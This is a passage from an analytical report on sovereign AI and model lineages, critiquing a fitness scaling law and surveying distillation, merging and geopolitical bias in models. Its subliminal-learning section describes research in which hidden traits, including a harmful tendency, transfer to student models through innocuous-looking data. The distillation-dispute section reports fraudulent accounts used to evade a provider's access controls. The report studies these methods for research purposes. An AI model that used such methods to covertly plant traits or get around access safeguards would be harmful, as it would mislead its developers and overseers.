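A country also does not rely on a single set of weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, notes that national strategies usually combine sovereign models, reserved for particular public needs, with commercial and open-source ones. It describes Vietnam as assembling a sovereign stack from domestic platforms and computing while working with Nvidia, the Japanese company NTT Data and China's Huawei. It would be hard to identify a single optimum for Vietnam in that mixture.

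Finally, two systems can have very different configurations and still be closely related. The configuration θ includes a model's size, and developers routinely release one model family in several sizes. A bank might run a small version distilled from the large one that a start-up uses. Proposition 1 would count the difference in size as divergence, although both belong to the same lineage.

### The Institutional Scaling Law

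Baciak and colleagues also propose a formula for how fitness depends on size, which they call the Institutional Scaling Law. For a model with N parameters it is

F(N) = w_C [1 − (N_c/N)^α] + w_T T₀ e^(−βN^γ) + w_A (N_r/N)^δ Φ(p) + w_Σ σ(ε)

The first term is capability, which rises with model size, but more and more slowly. The second is trust, which starts from T₀ and decays as the model grows, at a rate set by β and γ. The third is affordability, which falls with size at a rate set by δ; the factor Φ(p) adjusts it for the numerical precision, p, at which the model runs. The last term is compliance. N_c and N_r are reference sizes. The paper also lists K, the number of steps in a chain of AI agents, among the inputs, but K does not appear on the right-hand side.

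To find the best size, N*, they set the slope of this curve to zero:

w_C α N_c^α / N^(α+1) = w_T βγT₀ N^(γ−1) e^(−βN^γ) + w_A δ N_r^δ Φ(p) / N^(δ+1)

Making a model slightly bigger adds capability but reduces trust and affordability. According to Baciak and colleagues, the gain and the loss balance at about 140 billion parameters for a Silicon Valley start-up, 45 billion for a regulated EU institution, and 23 billion for an emerging economy with little money to spend.

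These figures are illustrations. The paper gives a value for only one of the constants that determine the best size, α (about 0.076), so nobody can reproduce the three sizes. It leaves calibration to future work and suggests estimating the weights from procurement data and regulatory filings, and the loss of trust from documented safety incidents.

The value of α comes from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of its size. Baciak and colleagues define capability as 1 minus that error. In the original law, N_c is about 88 trillion parameters, which would give every smaller model a negative capability score. They therefore need a different N_c, and the best size depends on the value they choose.

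It is also unclear whether N includes all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones. The cost per query of South Korea's Solar Open 2 depends mainly on its 15 billion active parameters, while its memory use depends on all 250 billion.

#### Compliance has no effect on the best size

The compliance term does not contain N, so it disappears from the slope. If the bank doubles its weight on compliance from 0.30 to 0.60 and shrinks the other three weights in proportion, to about 0.11, 0.20 and 0.09, every remaining term in the equation for N* shrinks by the same factor. The best size therefore does not change.

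The paper says that "sovereignty misalignment" helps lower the fitness of very large models, but nothing in the formula produces this effect. The compliance term σ(ε) depends only on the environment, so a French bank gets the same score whether it sends its prompts to a foreign company or runs a model on its own computers. A theory of sovereign AI should distinguish these cases. The original definition of fitness can, because it lets compliance depend on the system as well.

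The formula could be repaired, for example by letting compliance fall once a model becomes too big for the chips available inside the country. A heavier weight on compliance would then favour smaller models, at least until the country bought more chips.

#### Very large models can become fitter again

Baciak and colleagues claim that above N* "bigger is worse". At very large sizes this is true only if the affordability exponent, δ, is small enough.

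Trust decays exponentially, so at very large sizes it is close to zero and can barely fall further. Changes in fitness then depend on capability, whose slope shrinks like 1/N^(α+1), and affordability, whose slope shrinks like 1/N^(δ+1). If δ is greater than α, the affordability penalty fades faster than the capability gain, and fitness starts to rise again.

This is the realistic case. The cost of querying an ordinary model, which uses all its parameters for every token, grows roughly in proportion to its size, so δ should be close to 1. If δ were 0.076, doubling the model's size would reduce its affordability by only 5%.

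A numerical example shows the shape. With N in billions, the constants are N_c = 1, N_r = 0.1, δ = 1, γ = 2, β = 7.92 × 10⁻⁶ and T₀ = Φ(p) = 1, chosen to put the bank's peak at 45 billion parameters, as in the paper. Beyond the peak, the bank's fitness falls until about 880 billion parameters and then rises. It never returns to its peak value of 0.39, because even an infinitely large model would have a fitness of only 0.20 (leaving compliance aside), which is the bank's capability weight.

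For the start-up, by contrast, the same constants give a fitness peak of about 0.27 at 104 billion parameters, but an infinitely large model would score 0.45. Any model with more than about 200 trillion parameters would beat the supposed optimum. No developer is likely to build one soon, so this has limited practical importance. Still, the formula does not prove what the authors say it proves, and with other constants the turning point would come at a smaller model size.

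### Does trust fall with size?

The scaling law depends heavily on the claim that bigger models are less trustworthy. Baciak and colleagues argue that large models have more unexpected abilities, are harder to audit, and have more opaque inner workings. They describe trust as falling "beyond a critical scale", but their formula has no such scale, since with positive β and γ trust falls from the first parameter.

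The work they build on does not show this. Han and colleagues use "trust" to mean the share of its accuracy that a model keeps after quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Mistral-7B solved 43.1% of a set of school mathematics problems at 16 bits and 39.4% at 4 bits, a trust score of 0.914. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times larger, fell from 91.9% to 91.7%, a trust score above 0.99, so the larger model was more trustworthy by this measure.

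Other measures point in different directions:

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether written reasoning reflects what influenced the answer | Almost no relation to size across 12 models | *Lie to Me* |
| Faithful use of evidence from tables | Rises with size, in models of up to 8 billion parameters | *RSAT* |
| Reliability of a model's checks on its own answers | No simple relation to size | *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* |
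| Robustness to attack, and treatment of subgroups | Worse after developers shrink a model | Earlier work cited in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* |
| Leaking private training data | Worse in larger models | *Generalizing Trust* |

In *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers the widest range of sizes, the number of active parameters explained only about 7% of the variation in how faithful the models' reasoning was, and two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56% and 81%. In *RSAT* (2026), Llama's score rose from 0.48 for its smallest version to 0.97 for its largest, but Qwen's smallest version already scored 0.85. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking improved with size within the Qwen family, but that a DeepSeek model about the same size as the larger Qwen was not equally reliable. These results suggest that how developers train a model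 can matter more than its size.

*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) cites studies that found shrunken models were easier to attack and disproportionately "forgot" some subgroups in the data. This should worry an institution that picks a small model because it seems safer.

The best support for Baciak and colleagues concerns privacy. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) explains that larger models tend to memorise more of their training data and so are more likely to leak it, which would matter to a bank that trains a model on its customers' records.

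None of these tests measures how hard a model is to audit, which is central to the authors' idea of trust. But size may not be the main factor here either. An auditor can learn more about Switzerland's Apertus, whose training data is public, than about a much smaller model that its developer keeps secret.

Baciak and colleagues offer a second argument about trust, based on how widely people use a model. If ε_k is now the chance of a damaging incident in the k-th setting where a model operates, the chance of getting through all K settings without one is

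T(K) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_K)

If each of a million settings carries a one-in-a-million risk of an incident, the chance of having no incidents at all is about 37%. The reasoning is sound if the incidents are independent, but the risk it describes comes from how widely a model is used rather than how large it is, so the same calculation would apply to a small model that became as popular as ChatGPT. People also go on trusting airlines and banks that have had incidents, so a model may not need a perfect record to be trusted.

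### Teams of small models

Baciak and colleagues have a further reason to expect every institution to want its own system. They argue that several small, specialised models working together can beat one frontier model, for instance a hospital's records model cooperating with a radiology model and a medical-coding model. They multiply the fitness of such a team by

1 + η · ρ(G) / √K

where K is now the number of models, ρ(G) is the share of pairs that exchange useful information, and η measures how well the team is coordinated. In their illustration for an EU institution, three models with 12 billion parameters in total score 0.82, while a frontier model with 400 billion scores 0.46.

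The comparison gives the bonus only to the small models, although a hospital could also put a frontier model in its team. The bonus also multiplies the whole fitness score, which implies that a team complies better with data-protection law when its members exchange more information, and that makes little sense. The paper's main real example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the paper concedes runs on a frontier-scale model, so it is evidence that tools and coordination help but not that small models do better than frontier models.

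### Training costs and shared models

The fitness model includes the cost of each query but not the cost of creating the model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which studies Brazil and Mexico, estimates that a usable national model would need $8 million to $14 million of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. A large country can spread the training cost over far more queries than a small one. A $10 million training cost adds a dollar to each query if people make 10 million queries, but only a tenth of a cent if they make 10 billion.

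A separate model is therefore worth training only if

v · Q · ΔF > S

where S is the cost of training it, Q is the number of queries it will answer, ΔF is how much fitter it is than the best existing alternative, and v is what one unit of fitness is worth per query. In the earlier example, the local model improves on the frontier model by 0.23 for the bank. Once the open-weight model is available, the improvement becomes −0.031, and the bank would not want the local model even if somebody else paid for its training.

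Customers with slightly different preferences usually settle for a shared product because the fixed costs of making a separate version for each would be too high. For the same reason, many governments with different requirements might share a handful of models.

Governments can adapt shared models, often cheaply. Fortune (2026) reports that the company Votee trained its sovereign model for about $250,000, and that governments, its most likely customers, do not need the most powerful systems. They can combine models, chips and computing power from different suppliers and add local changes, with help from free Chinese models. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting open-weight models for sovereign use, argues that sovereignty now depends on the skill to make more than narrow changes to a model, rather than the capital to train one from scratch. Adaptation has often improved a model in one area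 while making it worse in others.

Even so, the bank and the start-up could each meet their own requirements by fine-tuning the same open-weight model, and their versions would share an ancestor. *Thomson* describes how they could diverge. If an institution builds each new version from its own previous one, its original dependence on the foreign model matters less with every generation. But this happens only if the institution keeps building on its own version when a better public model comes out, and the fitness model includes no reason for it to do so.

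Baciak and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They describe their recent examples as observational and accept that other theories might explain them equally well. They also say that the strongest test, a controlled comparison of small specialised systems with frontier models across many institutions, has yet to be done. However, they maintain that the mathematics holds without the biological metaphor. A useful test of Proposition 1 would record which systems similar institutions in different countries choose, what alternatives they had, and which models the chosen systems descend from. If banks in Paris, Mumbai and São Paulo mostly chose adapted versions of the same few models, their different requirements would have produced variety without separate lineages.

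## Which steps in building a model separate the lineages, and which mix them?

If banks in Paris, Mumbai and São Paulo all adapt the same open-weight model, their versions start out closely related. The versions could become less alike if each bank kept training its own copy, or stay similar if all three kept copying from the same sources. A lineage is isolated only if something stops traits from passing between models. Many steps in building a model make it different from others, but few create such a barrier.

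### Corpus and tokenizer

The text that developers use for pre-training, called the corpus, determines which languages a base model handles well and whose accounts of events it is trained on most. National developers can add text that foreign developers lack, as South Korea did when it bought books, news articles and broadcasts for its contest. But pre-training takes trillions of tokens, and most developers get a large part of them from the same web, so national material is usually a small addition.

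The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. A tokenizer built mainly from English text may keep "government" whole but break the Hindi word for it into several pieces. Hindi text then takes more tokens, so it costs more to process and less of it fits in a prompt. This gives an Indian developer who trains from scratch a good reason to build a new tokenizer.

A new tokenizer makes it harder to distill a model using another model's token probabilities. In distillation, a student model can learn from the text a teacher model writes or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information, but the two models' tokens have to correspond. If token 5,000 means "river" in one vocabulary and "tax" in the other, comparing the probabilities the models assign to it is meaningless. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*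 (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the tokens that are the same in both vocabularies. A developer can also train on the teacher's text alone, which any tokenizer can split.

### Post-training to national rules

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Developers can comply by training a model to refuse or deflect certain questions, adding filters, or doing both.

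The American rule is much narrower because it applies only to the government's own purchases. A presidential order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology to keep out is "diversity, equity and inclusion". Companies can still sell other models to everyone else. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing, for instance, the standing instructions they give a model.

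Both rules make models differ more on political questions, but neither changes a model's ancestry. A developer could post-train a separate version of the same base model for each market. The rules also don't affect most skills, such as proving theorems or fixing programs.

Developers may copy foreign models to comply with domestic rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, an American model helped produce a trait that distinguishes Chinese models from American ones.

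### Chips and software

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. They have their own software, so a developer who switches from Nvidia's CUDA has to convert or rewrite code. Competitive chips are also harder to make in China. ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is limited to a 7-nanometre process, while TSMC in Taiwan uses a more advanced 3-nanometre process. It puts the resulting lag at two to three years.

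In one study, three researchers at South China Normal University compared policies, supply chains, patents, nearly 500,000 research papers and the test scores of 13 models. They conclude that the United States, China and Europe are on diverging paths that may already be hard to reverse, partly because chip factories take three to five years to build. The study is reasonable evidence of a split in policy and hardware, but much weaker evidence of a split between models. The models' combined scores were close (95 out of 100 for GPT-4, 90 for Qwen2.5 and 89 for Mistral Large 2), and these three models are now old. Test scores also don't measure whether developers can transfer traits from one model to another.

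A model's weights are lists of numbers that can be used on chips other than the ones that produced them. Once engineers have written code to run the model's design on a different chip, the same weights give nearly the same answers, with small differences from rounding. The Korean company Rebellions did this when it ran SK Telecom's A.X K1 on its own processors. Even if Zhipu had trained GLM-5, or DeepSeek had trained V4, without Nvidia chips, developers elsewhere could still run, fine-tune or distil the model. A complete Chinese hardware stack would protect China's developers from an American ban on chips, but developers in other countries could still build on their models.

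### Training successors on a line's own outputs

Developers often train new models on text written by earlier ones, because it is cheaper than paying people to write it. If a laboratory used only text from its own models, those models' peculiarities might build up from one generation to the next. Research on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait, offers some evidence on this.

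Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025. In their main experiment, they gave a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. They fine-tuned a control student on numbers from a copy that had not been given the trait. The first student was much more likely than the control to name the teacher's favourite animal as its own, although its fine-tuning data contained no words. The effect also appeared when the teacher, instead of numbers, produced computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a harmful tendency rather than a favourite animal. It mostly failed to appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

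Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which Tang and colleagues summarise, depends on that shared starting point. In simplified form, let θ₀ be the weights of the shared base and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is the small change that made it love owls. For an input x, the teacher's output differs from the base's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) measures how much each weight affects the output. One step of training the student to match the teacher on x changes its weights by

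δ = η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η · ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever x is, so imitating the teacher on lists of numbers cannot move the student away from the teacher's overall change, and usually moves it closer. The student may therefore pick up the teacher's preference for owls along with its number patterns. The argument does not apply to a student with a different base, because the same weight has a different function there. Even with a shared base, it holds only for small changes and does not predict how strong the effect will be.

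Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed such a trait for ten generations. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained each generation on numbers generated by the one before. The fine-tuned teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The untreated model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lines for having teachers that produced plenty of usable numbers.

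The trait faded. Vo and colleagues describe a similar result by other researchers, who followed seven traits and found that most runs weakened or preserved them. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. These results give little support to the idea that a closed line will keep drifting away from the rest. However, each generation in both experiments started again from the original base model. A laboratory that continued from its previous model's weights would presumably keep more of that model's traits.

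A faded trait may also be hard to detect. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default standing instruction, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the change. An institution that tested only its model's answers could miss an inherited trait.

### How far do hidden traits travel?

Even a shared base does not guarantee subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports experiments in which each student had the same base as its teacher. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

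Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the standing instruction. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the instruction used in training but only 13% without it, not far above the original 9%. Tang and colleagues did transmit a trait while training all the weights, so LoRA is not strictly necessary, but their model had only 160 million parameters.

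Studies conflict on whether a model can pass traits to an unrelated model through the data it generates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number sequences carried no traits between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model, in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little transfer. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, whereas a Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%. The amount of data may explain part of the conflict, since the earlier experiments typically used about 10,000 sequences. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher was told it was GPT. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's examples then ranked GPT first among possible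 identities, even though the data never mentioned the name.

Tang and colleagues distinguished between different meanings of "the same model". They used Pythia, a family of research models whose developers trained several versions with different random starting weights or a different order of training data. For each combination, they tried many training settings and counted how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

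| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither, and the design differs too (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Hidden traits can therefore pass between models that don't share a base, but the effect is far stronger when they do. This need for a shared base is only a partial barrier, but it is the closest thing in AI to the barrier between biological species. It matters mainly when traits are carried by data unrelated to them, such as numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two experiments in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after the researchers had filtered out direct references to those preferences.

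### Why merging needs a common base and distillation does not

Merging combines the weights of two models directly, usually by some form of averaging. A network with two internal units shows why this can fail. Suppose its output is

f(x) = max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x)

In one model, training has produced a = 1 and b = −1, so the network returns the size of x without its sign. It returns 3 for both x = 3 and x = −3. Another model, trained separately, has a = −1 and b = 1. It gives exactly the same answers, but the roles of its two units are swapped. Averaging the two models' weights gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

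Now suppose both models are fine-tuned copies of the first, one with a = 1.1 and b = −1, the other with a = 1 and b = −1.1. Their average is a = 1.05 and b = −1.05, which works well because each unit has the same function in both copies. Real networks have thousands of interchangeable units in every layer, and separate training runs almost never arrange them the same way. Engineers can sometimes reorder the units before averaging, but the two models still need closely matching designs. Two descendants of Qwen are therefore good candidates for merging, while Korea's Solar Open 2 and Switzerland's Apertus, which share no ancestor, are not.

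Distillation can pass skills between lineages even when merging is impossible and subliminal learning is weak, because the student learns from the teacher's answers and can store what it learns anywhere in its own network. The student learns only from the questions the developers ask, and it may be too small to learn everything the teacher can do, but these limits apply whether or not the two models share an ancestor.

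### Open weights and other common sources

Starting from published weights mixes lineages more thoroughly than distillation does, because the developer inherits everything in the original model, including undiscovered flaws. The national models adapted this way descend from only a few model families, mainly Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral's models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A national programme that starts from open weights inherits this lag and falls further behind while it adapts the model. But the lag is small compared with the time and money needed to train a competitive model from scratch. As long as it stays that small, programmes will tend to restart from newer open-weight models, each of which brings in new foreign traits.

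Published research also spreads methods. Any laboratory with the skill can apply the methods in DeepSeek's papers on mixture-of-experts models, and all the Korean finalists borrowed from published designs. Borrowing a method does not give a model a new ancestor, but it does mean that developers of separate lineages learn from each other's work.

Machine-written text on the web may also spread some traits unintentionally, since a model can pick up preferences from prose written by a model of another family. The effect is probably much weaker than in experiments, because web text mixes writing by many models and people, whereas every training example in the experiments comes from a single teacher model with a strong bias.

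### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), is the largest study of descent among open models. They collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the parent models that developers had declared. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 descendants over five generations. Merged models were much rarer than other descendants.

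Resemblance was measured by comparing the words and tags in the models' descriptions, such as licence, language and task, with more weight given to rarer terms. Members of the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Models fine-tuned from the same parent also generally resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite result, because one set of mutations separates a child from its parent, while two sets separate siblings. The children must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

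One of those directions was towards English. Base models often list many languages, while their descendants list only a few, usually including English. More than three-quarters of the models that declared any language listed English. Chinese came second with 4.4%, and Laufer and colleagues found no comparable drift towards it even though Chinese developers were publishing more models. Developers did specialise, but mostly in English, which was already dominant. If national specialisation were the main force in open AI, we would expect the descendants of multilingual models to specialise mostly in languages such as Korean, Arabic or Hindi.

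The study records what developers declare about their models, not how the models behave. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in descriptions automatically, since about 30% of derived models have descriptions with a phrase indicating this. The counting method also exaggerates drift. If a developer fine-tunes a model that lists 21 languages and lists only English for the new model, the study records 20 changes towards English. A hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a model that serves a whole country, while a ministry's private system does not appear. The study therefore describes the open ecosystem well but could easily miss a few important national lines.

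Other evidence suggests that descent affects skill as well as labels. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how 2,934 models would do on six sets of tests. Adding information about each model's parents and descendants raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

Licences do not seem to be much of a barrier to mixing lineages. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of fine-tuned models had a different declared licence from their parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive to permissive licences, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.

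### The distillation disputes

Models can also acquire traits from closed models, with or without the owners' permission. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. According to Just Security, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of developing ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. DeepSeek had not publicly answered the allegations when Liu reported them.

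Anthropic made its own accusation on 23 February, claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. According to Anthropic, the laboratories wanted Claude's skills in programming, using tools and reasoning, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, using it as a reward model for training. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Its post describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records.

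The dispute then spread to governments. In July, researchers objected to American claims that Moonshot had distilled other companies' models to make Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies use distillation too, according to a report in the Chinese state-owned Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. At the end of September,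 OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Both sides agree that distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate, for example when a laboratory makes a smaller version of its own model. The two sides disagree about whether Chinese companies obtained the outputs by fraud and how much those companies gained. Anthropic contends that the three laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that this strengthens the case for export controls, which it has long supported.

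The numbers it gives do not show how much the companies gained. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the 9.37 trillion in the collection used to train Spain's ALIA-40B. That would be trivial for pre-training, but post-training uses far less data, and a few billion well-chosen tokens could make a real difference there. EconoTimes notes that neither the American agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

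The isolation of the lineages depends more on whether the copying has stopped than on who was in the right. American companies prohibit it, and Anthropic has blocked accounts and strengthened its checks. Yet Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes a case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, so distillers could reach even Anthropic's most advanced models.

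If these accounts are accurate, Chinese and American lineages are not isolated. Even if they are false, traits still flow from China to the rest of the world through Qwen and other open weights, which anyone can confirm. Isolation would become plausible if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and American developers found a way to make their models' answers useless for training. Anthropic says it is working on safeguards like this that would not make Claude worse for ordinary customers.

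### Finding undeclared descent

Hugging Face lets developers name a model's parent, but they don't have to, and nobody checks. When two sets of weights are available, an investigator can compare them directly, as critics did with Naver's vision encoder, but similarity alone does not show which model came first. One method is to infer the order from the statistical distribution of the weights, which tends to change with fine-tuning.

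Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, do without the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit much of that increase. For two models f and m and a set of n examples from one task, they calculate

d(f → m) = (1/n) · Σ [ S_m − S_f ]

where S is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each token of the correct answer. Suppose that f was fine-tuned on legal questions, and that m gives much higher probabilities than f to a set of medical answers but about the same to the legal ones. Then m probably descends from f through medical fine-tuning. If m had lost the legal improvement as well, f would be a poor candidate for its parent.

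The method found the correct parent 74% of the time when investigators had the actual training examples. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in the seven-model families that made up most of the test. But the method assumes that investigators know every task used in fine-tuning and have every model in the family, which would rarely be true for a secret military or commercial model. It also cannot handle merged models, which have more than one parent.

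Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, address deliberate deception about lineage, such as a company hiding that it built on someone else's model or falsely claiming to have created the ancestor of a successful one. Their method subtracts one model's weights from the other's to isolate what fine-tuning changed, then tests whether the parent's knowledge matches what the child kept plus what it lost. A mismatch is evidence against descent, but a match doesn't prove descent because their theorem makes consistency necessary, not sufficient. The method also needs both models' weights, which they expect an investigator to obtain through legal channels. That would be difficult if the suspect model belonged to a foreign government.

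Neither method is designed to detect distillation, which may leave the two models with no shared weights. Investigators can compare the models' answers, but similar answers could also come from similar training text. Anthropic therefore relied on records of who had used Claude, and a developer accused of copying has to produce records of its own. Upstage disclosed its full training record when critics claimed that its model descended from Zhipu's, and that record was better evidence than any similarity score.

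## Do models from different countries already behave differently?

Researchers have found clear national differences in how models handle political questions, especially questions about China. They have also found that models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. Such comparisons require testing, because a developer's records can show which models a new one descends from but not whether it behaves differently. The test results depend heavily on the prompt's language and the question's form, and many of the studies cover only a handful of models.

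### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find out when a model begins to prefer one country over another. They compared seven open-weight base models with the chat models that the same developers had made from them by post-training. Four of the pairs come from China, two from the United States and one from France.

Their test has 79 short scenarios, each about a conflict between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the other country claims a navigation error. Bladon and Bent filled in the names of eight countries, which make 28 pairs, and ran the scenarios in English, French and Chinese. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should call China the more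 justified country and its opponent the less justified one. In many scenarios the answers were not consistent in this way, so the main results use only the 31 scenarios that passed this check in at least 70% of model-language combinations. A looser threshold of 50% admitted 75 scenarios and gave results in the same direction.

Bladon and Bent express preferences in log-odds. Instead of counting answers, they read off the probability that the model assigns to each of the two permitted answers and calculate

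log-odds = ln P(China) − ln P(opponent)

A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Negative scores favour the opponent. The table gives average scores for English prompts. The approximate values follow from other figures in the paper.

| Model | Maker's country | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
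| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | about −0.3 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | France | about −0.7 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Six of the seven models moved in what Bladon and Bent call the maker's direction, towards China for Chinese developers and away from it for Western ones. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved away from China. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training rather than in pre-training text.

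The case is strongest for Qwen, whose base model was close to neutral but whose chat model favoured China by about 18 to 1. (The paper calls this an 18-fold shift in the odds, but the shift from the base model is about 21-fold.) The preference appeared in nearly every type of scenario, even with invented countries. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" over the English-sounding "Bretherland", and Mistral did the reverse. Telling Qwen to answer neutrally cut its preference by roughly half. But when Qwen first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, its score fell to +0.84, and it chose China's side about as often as the opponent's. A strong preference in instant answers may therefore have much less effect on the longer answers people usually read.

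The evidence for the general claim is weaker. If post-training moved each model in a random direction, at least six of the seven would match the maker's direction, or at least six would oppose it, 12.5% of the time (a binomial p-value of 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05). A t-test, which accounts for the size of each change, gives a p-value of 0.032. But GLM's base model behaved so unlike the other six that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already had some post-training, and leaving GLM out raises that p-value to about 0.07.

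Adding scenarios would do little to fix this, because the limit is the number of makers. The same problem affects *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which compares four Chinese models with four American ones. There are only 70 ways to label four of the eight models Chinese and the other four American, so even a perfect split could not give a p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014.

The "maker's direction" is also a narrow measure, because it records only favour towards China. Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on favour towards France in English, so its shift against China is unlikely to reflect a preference for France. Mistral's scores are also unreliable, because the log-odds compare two answers that its models would rarely have given. Its base model assigned the two permitted answers only 0.04% of its probability, and its chat model assigned them 9% in English. Most of the other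 models assigned them at least 97%.

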